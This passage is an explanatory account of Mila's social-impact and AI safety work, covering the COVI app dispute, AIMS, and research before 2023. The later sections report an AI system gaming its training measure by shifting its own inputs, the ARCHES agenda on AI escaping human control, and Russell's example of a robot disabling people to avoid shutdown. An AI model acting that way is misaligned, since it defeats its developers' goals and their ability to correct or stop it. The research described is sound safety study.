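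Their main doubt was whether COVI worked. Nobody had tried it outside a simulation, whereas Switzerland was testing its own app on soldiers and hospital staff before a national launch. The critics warned of serious errors in the first weeks or months, until real data corrected the model. Bengio agreed that the results needed a real trial, and answered that the app would gather the data to correct itself. It would have, but the first users would have followed its advice while its model was still being corrected. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a separate non-profit, pointed out that someone wrongly told that their risk was low might take more chances, and asked who would be responsible for the harm.

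Bluetooth was another weakness. Walls and bodies weaken its signal, so it measures distance poorly, and the risk of infection depends heavily on distance. Bengio replied, convincingly in principle, that a yes-or-no app may send someone into quarantine because of one bad measurement, while COVI could weigh many uncertain clues and issue a milder warning.

The two sides also disagreed about how many people would have to use COVI. Earlier simulations had suggested about 60 per cent of the population, but 23 per cent of Quebecers, and 65 per cent of those aged 75 and over, had no smartphone, so the people most at risk from the virus were the least likely to benefit. Bengio replied that the 60 per cent figure applied to yes-or-no tracing, and that COVI could still produce warnings for whole neighbourhoods with far fewer users. But his team's test had assumed 60 per cent, so it could not show how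 well COVI would work with fewer.

Langlois also objected that COVI collected more data than it needed to warn individuals, because it was also meant for studying the epidemic. Bengio said that its only purpose was to predict risk, which depended on details such as age, and that users could receive warnings without sharing their answers. But a simpler app could warn people without asking any health questions. The additional data might have improved COVI's predictions, but this was unproven.

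As evidence of consultation, Bengio could point to changes the team had made for health authorities in Ontario and British Columbia, and to a human rights lawyer charged with including vulnerable groups. The observatory's researchers replied that one expert was no substitute for asking those groups directly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that the white paper did not name the civil-society organisations Mila had consulted. The team, working in weeks during a lockdown, could hardly have matched the consultation in the Declaration's workshops, but it was asking millions of people for their trust.

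Patriquin reported on 4 June that the federal government had ruled COVI out. A single anonymous source told him that the government was uneasy about the amount of data and that several provinces preferred something simpler. The government's next step fits that account. On 11 June it told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it would use technology from Google and Apple, which recorded only proximity, according to the office's *Privacy review of the COVID Alert exposure notification application*. COVI did not fit that technology easily, because the companies barred apps from using location services and from obtaining advance consent to send out warnings. The observatory's first version came out on 3 June and the ethics institute's critique on 9 June, so neither is likely to have decided the matter.

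The government launched COVID Alert on 31 July, according to the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App*. Mila had already decided not to release COVI, so that Canadians would not be split between two apps, and promised to share its code with researchers and other governments. In *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, a statement written with Pisano, Bengio accepted the decision and said the project had started a useful public discussion. It did, but no member of the public ever used the app, and the effect it would have had on infections remains unknown.

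### Reading companies' statements on slavery

In the AI against Modern Slavery (AIMS) project, Mila worked with The Future Society, a non-profit concerned with AI policy, on a program to check whether companies' statements about forced labour met legal requirements. The human rights group Walk Free supported the project. Countries such as Australia and the United Kingdom require large companies to report each year on what they do about forced labour in their supply chains, but there are thousands of these statements and few people to read them.

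It is hard to tell action from reassurance in companies' statements on modern slavery. An auditor could verify "we inspected 40 suppliers and ended two contracts", but "we take modern slavery very seriously" commits a company to nothing. In *AIMS.au* (2025), Bora and colleagues had people label the sentences of 5,731 Australian statements by whether they met each legal requirement. Language models trained on these labels were better at finding the relevant sentences than models given only instructions. In *AIMSCheck* (2025), Bora and a partly different team added statements from Britain and Canada, and found that models trained on the Australian statements also worked well on these.

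This project has the most useful measured results of the three because regulators could apply them directly. However, the results concern only documents. A company can describe its inspections in full and still have forced labour in its factories, which a program that reads only the statement will not detect. These papers do not address whether faster checking leads to better enforcement or to fewer people in forced labour.

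Mila still lists AIMS as a current project, along with two others from the same years, Biasly and Infrared. Biasly finds misogynistic language in text and suggests how to rewrite it. Four researchers began it as a tool for removing gender bias from AI training data, and the team later published a set of film subtitles that experts had labelled for subtle misogyny. Infrared, led by Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill, searches online advertisements for patterns that suggest human trafficking, such as one group advertising many people. Mila says that survivors, lawyers and criminologists advised the team. It also says the tool "could lead to more lives being helped or saved", though this is not yet a finding. A false match could also bring the police to someone who is not a victim.

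### Courses and advice to governments

AI for Humanity also tried to change how Mila's own researchers worked. In autumn 2022 it launched Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning (TRAIL), a five-week course for Mila students on designing and running research responsibly. Mila, a community of more than 1,000 people, reported that the first group was full but did not give the number of places. The course was voluntary, so it probably attracted students who already cared about the subject. Mila's report was written during the first course, too early to show whether those who took it later planned their research differently from other students. A version for companies followed.

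The policy work consisted mostly of books and reports. Mila and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, invited proposals on neglected questions in AI policy. The resulting book, *Missing Links in AI Governance*, was due "later this year" according to the 2020-21 report, but came out in 2023. The department also produced *AI & Cities* with UN-Habitat, the UN programme for cities, and presented it in Toronto in October 2022. It advises local governments on the risks of AI and how to manage them. Mila describes the contents of both works but does not name any government or city that changed a policy because of them.

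Mila's researchers had more formal roles in the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 in 2020 and had 25 member countries by 2022. Catherine Régis, the law professor who had worked on the Montreal Declaration, co-chaired the partnership's group on responsible AI, and Bengio co-led a committee on drug discovery. David Rolnick of McGill was a lead author of the partnership's report on AI and climate change, which made 48 recommendations to governments at the UN climate conference in November 2021. Mila does not say how many of the recommendations governments followed.

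Mila received its most direct request from a lawmaking body just after this period, in spring 2023. The federal innovation ministry asked it to convene experts to define "psychological harm" for Bill C-27, which included Canada's proposed AI law. Mila delivered a review of the research, but the bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

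## Research on the risks of advanced AI before 2023

A few people at Mila studied the risk of AI systems escaping human control, as part of AI safety, the technical research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The Montreal Declaration has no clause on this risk, and none of the AI for Humanity projects described above dealt with it. In July 2017, the month the universities incorporated Mila, a large grant for AI safety research came from a source other than the federal and Quebec governments.

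### The Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded AI safety research at Mila with a grant of US$2.4 million over four years (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017). Of this, US$1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and US$800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Bengio said he could productively use another US$400,000 a year for safety research, Pineau and Precup estimated US$200,000, and Open Philanthropy agreed to both amounts.

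The grant was worth about C$3 million, at a time when the federal and Quebec governments were committing up to C$124 million to Mila. But at US$600,000 a year, it was more than four times the amount recorded for AI for Humanity in Mila's 2019-20 accounts. The comparison is rough because the grant paid for research, which the AI for Humanity figure probably excludes.

Open Philanthropy thought the laboratory was already fairly well funded, and was more interested in the people who passed through it. Many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time with Bengio before moving to other universities or companies, so students who took up safety in Montreal might carry that interest elsewhere. Bengio had proposed several projects, but his students would be free to follow their own ideas and to ask other safety researchers which work would be most useful.

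Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy does not say what they objected to, and Mila staff reviewed its account before publication. It replied that disagreement was normal in a new field, and that the grant would be worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed. But it set criteria for judging the grant in 2020. It would probably renew if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio better understood each other's views on why the work was valuable. It would probably not renew if half or more of the money was going to research it did not find particularly promising.

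The grant was apparently not renewed. Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to the institute under its old name, this one and a smaller one from 2021. The notice for the second, *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions only the July 2017 grant as earlier support. Bengio may not have asked for more, so this does not mean that the research failed the test.

In November 2021 Mila received $295,900 to study AI consciousness and "moral patienthood", or whether an AI system's interests could matter morally. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records a companion grant of $266,200 to the university two months earlier. The money was for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops, and the partners included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy classed the project under risks from advanced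 AI, although the research is at least as much about harm to AI systems as about harm from them.

### How a change in training reveals a hidden incentive

David Krueger, a doctoral student at Mila, co-wrote two of the institute's clearest contributions to AI safety in this period.

A news site might judge its recommendation program by how well it predicts what users will click. The program can improve its score by learning users' tastes, but the score also rises if the users change, for example if moderate readers leave and the remaining ones are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The site's measure of success rewards this shift even though the owners did not intend it.

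Many programs never find the second route because their training accounts only for the current prediction, so the incentive is present but hidden. The researchers wanted to know whether a different training method could reveal it without changing the measure of success.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and receives these points:

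| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A program that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating is a failure because it means that the program gives up points now and so changes the situation it will face later, as a recommender might by driving readers away.

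With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then kept the points the same but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies settings such as the speed of learning. In the last round before selection, a copy that has been cooperating scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −½, so the cooperators survive. In large populations, the programs often failed the test by cooperating, and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

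Programs failed even when selection took place after every round, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. The researchers suggested a second cause, that cooperation tends to occur together with high scores because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. To check this, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

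Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the copies between parallel games. When a copy cooperates, the extra point then goes to whichever copy takes its place, so the cooperating copy gains no advantage in the selection. This cut cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with only ten copies and selection after every round.

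The remedy did not work in a more realistic setting. The team simulated a news site whose users became more interested in whatever topic the program put at the top, and used the site more when the top article interested them. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Programs trained with it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Compared with equally accurate programs trained without it, these programs caused less change below 60 per cent accuracy but more above it, so better predictions alone do not explain the greater change.

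The simulation is weak evidence about real news sites because, as the researchers emphasise, they built the shift into it. The game is more convincing because it only has to show that a developer can specify the right goal, change the training method, and get a program that pursues the goal in ways nobody wanted. Krueger and colleagues connect this to advanced AI, where many safety concerns involve systems that acquire incentives to influence the world. Mila deserves only part of the credit, as Krueger and Leike had begun the work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

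### An agenda for preventing extinction

In 2020, Krueger also wrote a long research agenda with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how AI could lead to human extinction and which technical research might prevent it. Critch and Krueger knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed this risk explicitly and at length.

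They begin with natural causes of extinction. Nature has changed little in 10,000 years, and humanity has survived those 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2), which here gives

$$\frac{1}{100+2} \approx 1\%$$

for the next century, at most. If extinction comes that soon, they conclude, human activity will almost certainly have caused it. This argument does not single out AI from the other human causes they mention, such as engineered disease and nuclear winter, or show that extinction is likely. Critch and Krueger say that they are not trying to make that case, and that the AI systems of 2020 posed no such risk.

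"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" centres on "prepotence", the minimal properties that would let an AI system cause an irreversible loss of human control. It uses this term instead of "superintelligence" because a system might become dangerous without matching human intelligence in general. Some of the scenarios it describes start with a developer who does not recognise that a system is prepotent, or that its goals differ from human ones. Others start with social conditions, such as a race between developers or people's growing dependence on machines.

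The agenda then sets out 29 research directions, grouped by how many people and AI systems are involved and by whether the aim is to understand, instruct or control the systems. One concerns ways to shut a system down or hand over its task. For each direction, Critch and Krueger also discuss how the research could do harm. They write that excluding every direction with possible bad effects would have left "a very empty document". The agenda is a useful overview, but it contains no experiments, and nobody could easily test whether a given direction lowers the risk of extinction.

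Safety research at McGill stayed closer to existing technology. *Safe Option-Critic* (2018), from Precup's group, is about building safety into programs that learn reusable skills by trial and error. Neither of Krueger's two works of 2020 mentions the Open Philanthropy grant in its acknowledgements, so neither should count as a result of it. The acknowledgements in the paper on hidden incentives include the safety teams at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and those in the agenda are mostly to people for long conversations.

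### What Mila and Bengio said about long-term risk

Mila did not present safety as one of its main activities. Its 2018-19 report has a chapter called "Socially responsible AI", which Mila replaced with "Social Influence" in the next year's report. Neither report has a chapter on AI safety. Chapter titles are a crude measure, however, because both reports also have a general research chapter that could cover safety.

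Bengio's interest in AI safety dated from about the time of the grant. In January 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. He said it had helped him with a grant he was working on, presumably the one from Open Philanthropy, and had introduced him to a community he did not know. He signed the conference's principles but had doubts about the one that designers should be able to assure that an AI system's goals match human values, and would have preferred a promise to "do our best". He also worried about people misusing AI for personal gain, and thought a more equal society would reduce that danger. He considered making AI beneficial for all "very central to the safety question".

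Bengio was much more dismissive a year later, in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). Asked about warnings of a superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself, he said he was not concerned and called the idea "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He said such scenarios did not fit the way researchers built AI, although that might change in a few decades. He was fine with some people studying the question, but thought the fears perhaps distracted from autonomous weapons, political advertising and biased data. Open Philanthropy had reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on safety and its own, but that overlap cannot have extended to how urgent these scenarios were.

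By 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, was less sure of his earlier view of these risks. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had co-written an article against fears of an AI takeover, and a reader preserved the Facebook discussion that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off, even if it had no instinct for survival or power, because it could not fetch coffee once it was off. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes.

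Bengio took a position between them. He thought researchers would probably learn to give machines suitable goals, but he was not sure, and he found it hard to rule out future systems clever enough to defeat the attempt. Even with better goals available, he thought, one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system on purpose. He considered such machines "not for tomorrow", but thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". This is a reasonable case for a small research programme, and Mila's work on these risks was roughly on that scale.

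### The change after 2022

Bengio began warning in 2023 that advanced AI could cause human extinction, according to the introduction to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. On 22 June 2023, he took part in a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Griffiths (2023) interviewed the speakers for the debate.

In *Sciences et dissonances*, a study of Canadian AI research from 2012 to 2023, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues cite Bengio as an example of experts who called AI "revolutionary" and then, within a few years, "dangerous". They also ask whether fear has become a new way to attract funding. That suggestion does not fit Mila's 2017 grant, which Bengio received a year before he publicly called the most extreme AI scenarios science fiction.

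Open Philanthropy later gave Mila US$2 million over two years for safety research. This was US$1 million a year, compared with US$600,000 a year under the first grant. By October 2024 Benjamin Prud'homme, who had directed AI for Humanity, was "Vice-President, Policy, Safety and Global Affairs". Mila's page *Benjamin Prud'homme* lists his responsibilities as policy, AI literacy, responsible AI and applied projects. These are close to his old department's work and do not include technical safety research.

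On 28 March 2025 Bengio stepped down as scientific director. He explained that his work on AI safety took a great deal of time and was hard to combine with administration (Mila, 2025). He remained a core member and became scientific advisor. Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal took over temporarily, and on 2 September Mila appointed Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI laboratory in Montreal.

By then Bengio was also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that started inside Mila and now has Mila as its operating partner. LawZero aims to build "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that do not act to achieve goals, and to use it to speed up scientific discovery and oversee agentic AI.
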